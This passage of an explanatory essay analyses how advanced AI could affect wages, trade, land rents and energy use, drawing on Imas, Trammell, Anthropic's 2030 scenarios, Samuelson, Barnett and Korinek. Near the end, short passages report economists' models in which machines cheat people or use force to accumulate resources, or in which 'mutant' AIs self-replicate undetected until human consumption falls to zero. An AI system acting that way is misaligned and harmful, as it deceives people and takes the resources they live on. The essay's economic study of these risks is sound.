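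Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that people would spend a lot on what he calls the relational sector, where part of the value of a service is that a person provides it. He expects this sector to grow, and it could include teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as the arts. His favourite example is Starbucks, which could easily automate its coffee but has been hiring more baristas because it found that customers like handwritten notes on their cups.

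Imas's main argument is historical. About 40% of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. People used money they saved on food to buy other things, and workers moved into the industries that made them. Imas cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and less than a quarter to changes in prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their money on restaurants, entertainment and education, so he expects everyone else to do the same as AI makes them richer.

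With Graelin Mandel, Imas also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had been involved. People seem to regard anything made with AI as easy to reproduce.

Philip Trammell, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether labour is a luxury, shows that even a mild preference for human services could have a huge effect. He imagines people whose satisfaction is

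10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods each person has and L is the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as people can. Suppose that L is always 1, since there is only one worker per person. When K is also 1, people spend 9% of their income on human services. When K is 5, they spend 52%, and when K is 10, they spend 99%. By then they have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, and competition drives its price down accordingly.

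Trammell nevertheless thinks that the labour share will probably fall towards zero. His formula assumes that machines keep making more of the same goods, but in reality they will also make new ones. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both economists, Trammell imagined a medieval Mongolian predicting what people would buy when they became much richer. The Mongolian might have reasoned that people can use only so many horses and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People did become much richer, but they bought cars and phones. In the United States, all wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP.

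Human services also take up the customer's time. A person who prefers driverless taxis won't take a ride with a human driver even if it's free, and will be less willing to sit through a play if something much more entertaining is available at home. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and other things could also stay scarce and compete with human services for people's money.

Patel's own objection is that AI-run firms don't spend their income on human services. When people buy machine-made goods, their money goes to these firms, which have no use for a human barista. People who sell such services can therefore earn money from the machine economy only through customers who own part of it or receive transfers from it. The richest owners may spend little of their wealth on these services. As Patel pointed out, Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta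 shares. If people who prefer to reinvest end up with most of the wealth, their preferences will determine what the economy produces.

The evidence for a large relational sector is thin. The art experiment measured how much people value having the only copy, not how much of their income they would spend on human work. Imas notes that relational industries employ nearly 50 million Americans, but most of them do work that no machine can do yet. A nurse's salary pays for both medical skill and kindness, and nobody knows how much of it nurses would still earn if a machine had all the skill.

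Imas acknowledges this problem and proposes asking people how much more they would pay to keep a human in one part of an otherwise automated service. He accepts that the labour share may fall and claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy. That's plausible as long as many people have money to spend on them.

### What could happen by 2030

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published much nearer-term projections for the American economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper models what happens if AI takes over some cognitive work, meaning the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. It leaves out advances in robotics. Even in its extreme scenario, AI affects only about half of cognitive tasks and 30% of all tasks, which is far from full automation.

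| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

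In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls to 45%, but the economy is 1.32 times as large as it would have been without AI, so their total income barely changes (45% of 1.32 is about 0.60, the same as without AI). Almost the entire gain goes to the owners of capital. A large amount of income also shifts between workers. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, partly because many of them have lost their jobs, while electricians, builders and others who do physical work gain nearly as much income as cognitive workers lose.

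The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, welcomes the result as evidence that labour income doesn't have to fall when labour's share does. He ran the scenarios for ten years and found that workers as a whole would need compensation only in the modest scenario. But Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots, and assuming that no machine will compete with the electricians is much bolder over ten years.

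Even the result for 2030 depends on how quickly the economy can add capital, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the return on capital rises by 1%, investors supply 3% more of it. If they supply only 1% more, average wages in the extreme scenario end up 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. GDP is then 21.3% higher and the labour share is 41.2%, which implies that total labour income falls by about 17%. If capital is available without limit at the usual return, total labour income rises by about 17%, so the estimate of hardly any change is in the middle of a wide range.

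The model also leaves out any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out and the authors acknowledge. Including it would make the extreme scenario worse, at least for a while. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and co-author Peter McCrory says they "are not predetermined" (Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026)).

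Cognitive workers' losses may be harder to compensate if AI advances less than in the extreme scenario. In that scenario, a payment of about 9% of GDP would restore their lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues also tried a case in which AI is only as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but mostly replaces workers instead of helping them, while capital is slow to expand. GDP rises by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. Trammell told Patel that this combination of widespread replacement and modest growth was possible but unlikely, because technology that can replace so many people should also make the economy grow very fast. But Korinek and colleagues produced it using only values they already considered reasonable.

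## How people could be left out of trade

The accountant in the last section earned $30 an hour because replacing an hour of their advice with compute would have cost that much. That assumes the firm has no costs besides the accountant's pay. Real firms also have to explain the job, check the result, wait for it and cover any mistakes. If these costs are high enough, a firm will turn away someone whose work is useful, and neither side will gain from trade.

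### When dealing with people costs too much

Suppose a firm would pay at most V to get a job done. Dealing with the person who does it costs C, and the person won't do it for less than R. They can agree on a price only if

V − C ≥ R

If an hour of the accountant's advice is worth $30 to the firm, but the firm must spend $4 on briefing, $6 on checking and $5 on insurance against mistakes, it will pay the accountant no more than $15. If those costs exceed $30, the firm won't take the advice even for free.

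Waiting can cost far more than any of these. Suppose a production line that earns $500 an hour sits idle until a repair is approved, which takes a machine one minute and a person an hour. Choosing the person costs an extra $492. The delay would cost nothing if the line could keep running in the meantime, so people would lose urgent work first.

Cheaper compute doesn't necessarily make people more likely to be left out of trade. If an AI needs 15 units of compute to produce the advice and 3 units to check the accountant's version, checking uses up a fifth of the advice's value whatever compute costs. But if better software cuts the 15 units to 3 and checking still takes 3, checking uses up all of that value and leaves nothing to pay the accountant.

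People who expect AI systems to ignore humanity often remark that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) estimated what ants could earn if we did. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, so she guesses that $5 would be enough to hire them. A colony of meat ants can carry off about 70 g of a carcass each day, and a small cafeteria probably drops about 50 g of crumbs. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. If cleaning the floor takes an hour, V is $35 and R is $5, so hiring the ants makes sense as long as C is below $30.

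Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants what to do, and ants may not have the memory to keep a promise. AI systems can talk to people, so she thinks the comparison between people and ants fails. But she also notes a less comforting difference. Ants can do jobs people can't, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, while AI systems may eventually be able to do everything people can.

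Some of her readers doubted that language was the main obstacle. A cleaner has to notice when the floor is clean and find the bin if someone has moved it, and an ant that understood English might still be unable to do either. Others raised the question of trust. If one worker in a hundred would sabotage a job and do $3,000 of damage, and the firm can't tell which one, C rises by $30 for every worker, which is as much as an hour of the accountant's advice is worth.

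Trade would not necessarily end once some technology could do whatever people do with fewer resources, although another reader argued that it would. If a machine can do a job for $12, a person who would accept $5 can still get it, provided that dealing with them costs less than $7. Cheaper machines reduce that margin, and the costs of dealing with people may then use up what remains.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that as AI output becomes cheap and plentiful, people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce resource. People could then work as verifiers, or as underwriters who take responsibility when something goes wrong. This is plausible as long as human customers, owners or courts insist on a human check. But the paper also warns that companies will often find it profitable to deploy unverified systems. An AI-run steelmaker and an AI-run robot maker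 would have even less reason to pay for a human inspector, unless the law required one.

### When firms stop making things for people

People with money could also lose out if firms stopped making what they need. Every product has fixed costs, such as design and safety testing, which are the same for a thousand buyers as for a million. Suppose a company sells a million cookers a year, each for $40 more than it costs to make. The invented figures below show when the company would keep making them.

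| | Buyers a year | Income after production costs | Fixed costs a year | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000,000 | $40m | $25m | Yes |
| The AI economy grows a hundredfold and people spend the same as before | 1,000,000 | $40m | $25m | Yes |
| Half the buyers lose their income | 500,000 | $20m | $25m | No |
| Factory space and testing become twice as expensive | 1,000,000 | $40m | $50m | No |
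| Most buyers lose their income, but AI makes design and testing very cheap | 100,000 | $4m | $2m | Yes |

Even if human spending became a tiny share of the economy, that alone wouldn't be a reason for an AI-run firm to give up a $15 million profit from selling to people, and if one firm did, a competitor could take it. A falling share does harm if the growth of the AI economy also raises fixed costs. If robot makers will pay more for the same factory space, the cooker company has to match them or leave.

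When half the buyers disappear, the company could try to raise its price. It would need to make $50 on each cooker instead of $40, and some of the remaining buyers would then drop out. Drug companies already face this problem with rare diseases, where a few patients have to cover the whole cost of developing a treatment.

People also benefit when companies buy chairs, lifts and air conditioning for their staff, because these orders help pay for factories that supply homes as well. AI-run firms would need much less of this equipment, so households might have to cover more of the factories' fixed costs.

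Ricardo's example leaves out this loss of variety because it has only two goods and no fixed costs. Conversable Economist's *Evidence on the Samuelson Conjecture* (2014) explains that economists since the 1980s have treated product variety as a separate gain from trade. How much variety people would lose depends mostly on whether AI cuts the cost of designing and testing products faster than human customers lose their incomes.

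### When other people buy from machines

Someone who owns nothing can still make a living by selling to other people, as many hairdressers do. But those customers can switch to AI-run firms too. In a town where 30 people own shares and 70 don't, the 30 might pay the 70 a total of $2 million a year for services such as haircuts and lessons. AI-run firms could then offer the same services for $1 million.

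The 30 shareholders can now save $1 million. The other 70 people can match the new price and live on half their old income of $2 million, or lose the sales altogether. They can still cut one another's hair, but they used that income to buy food and medicine that none of them can make.

A poor country that loses its factory exports is in much the same position. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that almost every country that has grown rich since Britain's industrial revolution started with textiles. Clothing factories use simple machines and a lot of labour, and their wages, though low, can be better than what people earn from subsistence farming. The column predicts that poor countries will lose this route out of poverty if robots become cheaper than their workers, because people don't buy socks to feel connected to whoever made them.

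In the column, the whole market moves as soon as a robot is cheaper, but wages would fall before the exports stopped. Suppose a worker sews four shirts an hour, and each shirt costs 20 cents to ship to a rich country. If a robot there can sew a shirt for 50 cents, the factory can charge at most 30 cents for sewing, so the worker can earn at most $1.20 an hour. If the robot's cost per shirt then falls below 20 cents, the factory will close even if its staff offer to work for nothing.

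The country might still have minerals to sell, but AI-run firms could mine them without local workers. The Argument raises the concern that whoever controls the government would collect the income and have no need to share it, and that rivals would fight for control. Rich countries could tax AI-run firms to support their own citizens, but they have rarely sent large amounts of money abroad for long. They would also have less reason to admit immigrants if they no longer needed workers.

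The column gives no figures for what robots cost, so it describes what could happen without showing how likely it is. It also acknowledges that cheap AI could help poor countries build industries that serve their own people. One reader suggested that a community could pool its money to buy a few robots, sell what they make and buy more. This growth would be like that of the loop of mines and robot makers, except that the community would own the robots. The community would need enough money for the first few robots and somewhere to use them.

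AI companies may also need foreign workers and factories for some time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States develops AGI first and has plenty of AI for cognitive work, while most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. American AI could then direct German workers to build robots with the machines they already have. If several AI companies competed to work with German firms, those firms might keep most of the gains, and the robots would be in Germany. A country with few factories would have much less to offer.

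### When AI gets better at what people sell

People could keep all their trading partners and still become poorer. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004), the economist Paul Samuelson showed how this can happen when a trading partner becomes more productive. In his example, the United States has 100 workers, China has 1,000, and there are three unnamed goods, which could be machinery, clothes and phones.

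| Output per worker | Machinery | Clothes | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| China, before | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| China, after | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

People in the United States and China spend a third of their income on each of three goods, which are machinery, clothes and phones. At first the United States sells machinery to China and buys clothes, and both countries make their own phones. One unit of machinery trades for one unit of clothes. Then Chinese workers become twice as good at making phones.

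Americans still trade two units of machinery for a phone. Chinese workers can now earn more by making phones, so some leave the clothing industry. Clothes become scarcer, and Americans get only half a unit of clothes for a unit of machinery. America's terms of trade, meaning how much it gets in return for what it sells, have worsened. Samuelson's figures imply the following amounts for the United States as a whole. He measures real income as the geometric mean of the three amounts (the cube root of their product).

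| | Machinery | Clothes | Phones | Real income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | 66.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Trading, before China improves | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 52.9 |
| Trading, after China improves | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

Americans lose 21% of their income, all of it in clothes, while total income in the two countries rises by 19%. Americans are still 26% better off than they would be without trade, so refusing to trade would make them worse off, leaving them with 33.3.

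Samuelson also gives a more extreme example with two goods, in which China becomes 16 times as good at making America's export. The two countries then have the same opportunity costs, so trade stops and the United States loses everything it had gained from it. If China instead becomes four times as good at making its own export, American income doubles.

How AI affects people's income similarly depends on what it gets better at. If people sell care and buy software, they gain when AI gets better at software and may lose when it gets better at care. A reader of Econlib's *Outsourcing Mud* (2004) noted that equal progress in every industry leaves comparative advantage unchanged, so a country would almost surely gain from it. But AI progress is uneven, and an AI that is far ahead at software and then catches up at care is much closer to Samuelson's harmful case.

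Samuelson's article appeared during a political row about American companies moving work overseas, and many economists thought the public had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Mankiw and Swagel say that people were wrong to read it as a retreat from support for free trade. Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan, in *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, distinguish between buying more services from abroad, which normally brings gains, and foreigners acquiring new skills, which is the subject of Samuelson's example. Panagariya (2005) testified that the usual case for free trade survives the arguments about outsourcing "without so much as a scratch".

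These replies support the decision to trade, which Samuelson hadn't attacked. He warned that a country trying to protect itself may be "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". The replies don't rule out a country losing when its trading partner improves.

Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Jing Zhang tested how likely such a loss is by simulating trade among 75 countries. As Conversable Economist reports, they compared equal progress in all of China's industries with faster progress in the ones where it lagged. The United States and most other countries did better in the second case, although Samuelson's argument suggests that the United States would do worse. Many countries already had the same strengths as China, so catching up in other industries made China less like the average country and a more useful trading partner.

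This is good evidence against Samuelson's worry about China, but it is much less reassuring about AI. As machines learn to teach and care for people, they become more like the average person, so the reason for the simulation's favorable result no longer applies.

Samuelson also treats all workers in a country as identical, which he calls his most important omission. If shareholders gain from AI and people without shares lose, the shareholders may gain enough to compensate everyone else. Samuelson scorned economists who stop there without asking whether anyone will actually pay that compensation.

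### What people could do without AI-run firms

If AI-run firms stopped dealing with people altogether, people could still trade with one another, as in the no-AI zone. Exclusion alone would therefore only return them to self-sufficiency. But after twenty years of trading with AI-run firms, they might have lost most of the skills, equipment and land that supported their old standard of living.

Trade itself can cause part of the loss. Suppose people leave software to the machines and work as carers. If the machines' owners end the trade a generation later, there may be nobody left who can write software or teach it. Ricardo's theorem doesn't guarantee that people will be as well off after trade ends as they were before it began.

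The number of people someone can trade with also matters. Econlib's *Globalization and Its Discontents* observes that many people would starve if they could never trade with anyone, and that Americans are lucky to have over 330 million people with different skills to trade with. Even so, Forethought notes that no country can make all the essential products it uses, and that advanced computer chips depend on steps carried out in many places. To illustrate the damage a sudden end to trade might do, it supposes that every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its usual level.

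Several moderate losses can together push a group below subsistence. Suppose its members used to have two baskets each, twice what they need to live on. Each year a tenth of their remaining equipment wears out and they can't replace it, so 35% is left after ten years. If output varies with the cube root of equipment, a common assumption in economic models, they are down to 1.4 baskets. If lost skills then reduce that by a fifth, they have 1.1. If the smaller market takes away another 30%, they have 0.8, less than the one basket they need.

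These figures are invented, and a group of a hundred million people would probably do much better than a village. It could repair old machines and would still have its books. The Amish live reasonably well with much older technology than their neighbours use. But many of them own farms, and they sell milk and furniture to outsiders and go to ordinary hospitals.

The people left out of trade with AI-run firms would also have the fewest resources for starting their own trading group. Anyone with shares or land would have something to offer those firms, and so little reason to join a group that did without them. The people left out might not be a small minority. In a model where larger trading groups grow faster, Forethought shows that 51 out of 100 equally rich people could trade only among themselves and eventually become far richer than the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to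 the remaining 25.

Without land, the group couldn't fall back on self-sufficiency, however many seeds and tools it had. It would be no better placed than the tenant farmer who lost a field to a data centre.

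## How AI-run firms could outbid people for land and energy

The tenant farmer lost the field because a data-centre developer could pay more for it. People across a whole economy could be outbid in the same way if AI-run firms keep adding machines while the supply of land stays fixed. Wages would then fall while rents rose, and people who live on a wage and pay rent would be hurt by both.

### Wages when land is fixed

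In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, which here stands for any fixed resource. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output, just as two identical Earths would produce twice as much as one. But companies can't add more land, so W stays the same.

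If AI can do every job, L includes AI workers as well as people. A worker earns their marginal product, which in this formula is a × Y/L, and the owner of an acre earns c × Y/W. Suppose that c is 0.1, so that landowners get a tenth of all income, and that AI-run firms multiply both labour and capital by 100.

- Output rises to 100^0.9, or about 63 times its old level.
- The wage changes by 63/100, so it falls to about 63% of its old level.
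- Rent per acre rises about 63-fold, because the same land now supports 63 times the output.

Better technology can rescue the wage. If A improves by more than 58%, workers earn more than they did at the start. But the same improvement also raises rent, to 100 times its old level. Dividing the wage by the rent gives the amount of land that a wage can pay for:

wage ÷ rent = (a/c) × (W/L)

Because A has dropped out of the formula, better technology doesn't change how much land a year's pay can rent. With 100 times as much labour and the same land, a year's pay rents a hundredth as much land as before. People might easily afford more films and medicines, but not more of anything that takes a lot of land to produce.

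Technology might have to improve quickly to offset the scarcity of land. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham imagines an AI workforce that starts at the equivalent of 100 million people and doubles every year. If total labour and capital also doubled every year, they would grow 100-fold in less than seven years, and technology would have to improve by about 7% a year to keep wages from falling.

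Productivity growth might well speed up. Cunningham uses a model in which productivity growth is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. If that number doubled every year instead of growing by 5%, productivity would grow 20 times as fast. Growth of 1% a year would become 20%, which would raise wages by 12% a year in Barnett's formula. Rent would more than double each year.

Barnett also thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about the period after that, when technology has little room left to improve. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Productivity must therefore nearly stop growing at some point, and from then on every extra machine lowers the wage.

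Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AI workers remove this floor on wages, because firms can profitably add more of them until their output only just covers their energy and upkeep. Barnett expects these to cost less than keeping a person alive, partly because people get tired and can't concentrate all day.

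Wages could also crash early if firms can copy AI workers much faster than they can build railways and factories. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.3, a hundredfold increase in labour alone would cut the wage to 16% of its old level. Barnett calls this version of his argument imprecise because AI would also help to build the railways.

In January 2025 Barnett put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. The formula can't be used to check these guesses, because it includes neither a date for AGI nor a limit on how fast technology can advance. The guesses also allow for regulation, customers who prefer human workers, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to manage things. They concern only wages, so he can still be broadly optimistic about how well people will live, as he is.

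### A plot that could feed a person or host machines

Suppose a year of someone's work is worth 200 machine-hours. The plot of land that grows their food could instead host machines that earn 1,000 machine-hours a year after all other costs. A farmer who wants to rent the plot has to match that 1,000 and recover it from whoever eats the food. A year's wages would therefore cover only a fifth of the plot's annual rent.

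A tenant with no other income can't afford to eat. Someone who owns their plot can keep farming it and spend their wages on other things. If they lease it to an AI-run firm, they have 1,000 a year in rent and 200 in wages, enough to rent a similar plot elsewhere with 200 left over. But owning a little land may not be enough. Someone with half a plot has 500 in rent and 200 in wages, which pays for only seven-tenths of the land they need. They would have to own four-fifths of a plot to break even.

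Whether the tenant can eat depends on the wage, the rent of a plot and the number of plots it takes to feed someone. If greenhouses could grow the same food on a tenth of the land, the tenant could afford the rent, which would be only 100. But if engineers also found a way to fit five times as many machines on a plot, the rent of a whole plot would rise to 5,000. A tenth of a plot would then cost 500, and the tenant's wage would pay for only two-fifths of the food they need.

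### People and machines as rival populations

Barnett treats machines as workers. Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) goes further and describes people and machines with the same equations. Both are "entities" that absorb resources, supply labour and become more or less numerous depending on how much they absorb. People absorb food and housing, while machines absorb electricity and spare parts. Economists usually call spending on people consumption and spending on machines investment, but spending on either uses up output that could have gone to the other.

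In symbols, next year's population of each kind is

N′ = G(x) × N

where N is this year's population and G(x) is how fast it grows when each member absorbs x. Subsistence is the amount at which G equals 1, so that the population just replaces itself. Korinek then asks which combinations of people and machines a fixed amount of land can support indefinitely. He calls the set of efficient combinations a Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until it presses against the food supply.

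A small example shows what the frontier looks like. Suppose there are 100 units of land, and output is the square root of the product of land and total work. A person does one unit of work and a machine does four, and each needs one unit of output to keep going. Half of all income is then rent, a much larger share than in Barnett's example.

| Who receives the rent from land | People | Machines | Output | A person's wage, as a share of subsistence |
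|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (no machines exist) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| People | 133 | 67 | 200 | 25% |
| Half people, half machines | 93 | 218 | 311 | 16% |
| Machines | 0 | 400 | 400 | 12.5% |

The land supports the most people when there are some machines, because each machine's work pays for its upkeep and also makes the land more valuable. Even then, wages cover only a quarter of what people need, so they live mainly on rent. If each machine did less than two units of work, it wouldn't be worth its upkeep, and the land would support the most people without machines. Korinek notes that one could describe the machines in this row either as human property or as "emancipated but broke", since they get nothing beyond their upkeep.

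Machines can receive rent in this sense without having legal rights. An AI-run firm that owns land and spends all its income on more machines has the same effect, whoever holds its shares. Korinek gives large technology companies as an early example, because they invest heavily in their own growth and their shareholders have little control.

Output is highest in the last row, where there are no people and machines produce only for other machines, as in the loop of mines and robot makers. The Darden School of Business, where Korinek teaches, quotes him as saying that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible. Showing that such an economy is possible gives no reason to expect one.

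Korinek also draws a conclusion about the long run. If machines keep becoming more productive, the human population dwindles towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- People keep all the rent, as in the second row of the table.
- Machines have no use for the fixed resources that people's goods require.
- Machines need something that only human labour can help to make.

AGI rules out the last condition by definition. The other two are easier to meet than they look, at least in the example. If machines become ten times as productive while people keep half the rent, the land can support 765 people instead of 93, because the total rent has grown so much. People die out only if their share of the rent keeps shrinking.

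In later slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek suggests that machines might accumulate resources because they are more productive, or because they are more patient and so save more of what they earn. They might also cheat people or use force.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers can't perfectly tell them from normal machines. The mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Competitive markets normally lead to Pareto efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses, but here prices direct resources to the mutants. The result depends on buyers failing to identify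 them, so better inspection could prevent it.

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), Korinek divided American spending in 2018 into consumption by people (68% of GDP), investment in machines (18%) and government spending, which both share (17%). He believes that 18% greatly understates the machines' share, because companies count much of their spending on AI as a running cost rather than as investment. But the investment figure also includes new houses, which people live in. The split is useful for thinking about how much machines already absorb, but it doesn't measure how far they have displaced people.

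### When rents don't rise

Land is less fixed than the formula assumes. AI-run firms could irrigate deserts, build upwards or put data centres on floating platforms. If they multiplied labour and capital by 100 and usable land by 10, the wage in Barnett's formula would fall to 79% of its old level, compared with 63% if land stayed fixed. Rent per acre would rise 8-fold instead of 63-fold. If usable land also grew 100-fold, neither the wage nor the rent would change. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth.

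Even if the amount of land is fixed, rent need not rise. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) works out when it does. People in the model own a general resource, such as energy, which they can use directly or turn into automated goods. They also own and use a fixed amount of land. M is the total amount of the resource, and E is the part that goes into automated goods. Because competition keeps the price of these goods at cost, E is also what people spend on them.

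That leaves M − E for people to use directly. Song assumes that for every unit they use directly, people spend a fixed amount k on land. Total rent is therefore

R = k × (M − E)

M and k don't change when automation improves, so rent rises only if total spending on automated goods falls. Lower prices don't always reduce that spending, because people may buy enough extra goods to spend as much as before. In the table, M is 100, k is 1, and AI cuts the price of automated goods to a tenth.

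| How many automated goods people buy | Spending on them | Total rent |
|---|---|---|
| The original amount, at the old price | 40 | 60 |
| 3 times as many | 12 | 88 |
| 10 times as many | 40 | 60 |
| 15 times as many | 60 | 40 |

How people respond to cheaper automated goods depends on how quickly they tire of them. If doubling the number they own cuts the value of one more by over half, they spend less on these goods in total and use the savings to bid for land. If the value falls by less than half, they spend more on the goods and rent falls. Song proves this for people with identical tastes and property.

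Likewise, a fixed stock of computers stops earning rent once better software lets it produce everything people want, but it keeps earning rent if it can't meet demand.

Song's result is correct, and it is a useful warning against assuming that AI must make land expensive. But all the buyers in the model are people who use land only for themselves. The model includes no AI-run firms that want land for machines, and the total resource doesn't grow.

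The model needs only one change to include such firms. Suppose they produce extra resources of their own and spend F of them on land, which people own. People now have F more to use directly and increase their own spending on land to match, so

R = k × (M − E) + (1 + k) × F

In the last row of the table, spending on automated goods has risen to 60 and rent has fallen to 40. If AI-run firms then spend 30 on land and people keep spending 60 on automated goods, total rent rises to 100. Rent and spending on automated goods are then both higher than at the start, which Song's condition rules out when people are the only buyers. People would still occupy 70% of the land, because they own it and the rent they receive lets them afford to outbid the firms for most of it. People who own no land would face a higher price.

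### How much energy there is

None of these models includes a date, so it helps to know how far away the physical limits are. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts human energy use at about 633 exajoules a year, or roughly 20 trillion watts. The Earth intercepts about 8,600 times that much power in sunlight, and the Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times as much as people use. Exponential growth in energy use would reach these limits sooner than their size suggests.

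| Growth in energy use | Years until it equals all sunlight reaching Earth | Years until it equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 910 | 3,060 |
| 3% a year | 300 | 1,020 |
| 15% a year | 60 | 200 |
| Doubling every year | 13 | 44 |

Nachtrieb and Smith consider growth of 15% because data centres' demand for electricity has recently grown at that rate. But AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so applying that rate to all energy makes growth reach the limits too soon. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, and the paper recommends planning to collect solar energy in space.) Annual doubling is worth considering, though, because *The Industrial Explosion* argues that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology.

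Heat would become a problem before sunlight ran out. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet has to warm up to radiate it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming as

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − albedo)))^¼ − 1]

where T is the Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and albedo is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Waste heat is now only 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the human contribution to the greenhouse effect.

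If energy use rose to about 500 times today's level, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by 6°C, which Balbi and Lingam treat as a plausible threshold for a collapse in biodiversity. Energy use would reach that level in about 300 years if it grew 2% a year, or in nine years if it doubled annually. Andreas M. (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, likewise expects that with 2% growth, heat would cap the world economy within a few centuries, unless output becomes less dependent on energy or moves into space.

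Solar power adds less heat than fusion or fossil fuels because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. The added heat comes from dark panels absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. With perfectly efficient black panels, this added heat equals 30% of the energy collected. Real panels convert only part of the light they absorb, so they add more heat per unit of electricity.

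These limits still leave an enormous amount of energy per person. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher calculates that capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth would provide about a million watts for each person. A human body runs on 100 watts, 20 of which power the brain. If computers were as efficient as brains, each person's share could run AI equivalent to 50,000 human brains.

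Supplying eight billion people with a million watts each would warm the Earth by about 4.6°C if the power came from fusion, and by 1.4°C if it came from ideal solar panels, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. Shulman considers heat the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around, and expects it to push industry off the planet. Computer chips have little need to be on Earth, and he estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does.

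Moving machines to space could protect tenants as well as the climate. Suppose running machines in orbit costs an AI-run firm 300 machine-hours a year more than running them on a plot on Earth, before rent. The firm will then pay at most 300 for the plot instead of 1,000. The tenant, who earns 200, still can't afford the whole plot, but could if the extra cost of orbit fell below 200. The cost of moving machines to space matters much more to the tenant than the amount of energy there.

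### Keeping some land and energy for people

Governments could also intervene directly by limiting data centres or taxing AI's owners, as Smith suggests in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Korinek lists other options, including a regular subsistence income, a "human reservation" that gives people restricted property rights over some resources, and steering technological progress. All of these have drawbacks, which vary widely.

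Barnett's formula gives a rough comparison of two policies. Suppose a limit on data centres holds the growth of labour and capital to 10-fold instead of 100-fold. The wage falls to 79% of its old level instead of 63%, so wages are 26% higher than they would be without the limit. But output rises to only 8 times its old level instead of 63 times, so the economy produces 87% less than it could have. Now suppose the government lets AI-run firms grow freely but reserves a tenth of all land for people. The formula implies that firms produce only about 1% less. Reserving half the land would reduce their output by about 7%.

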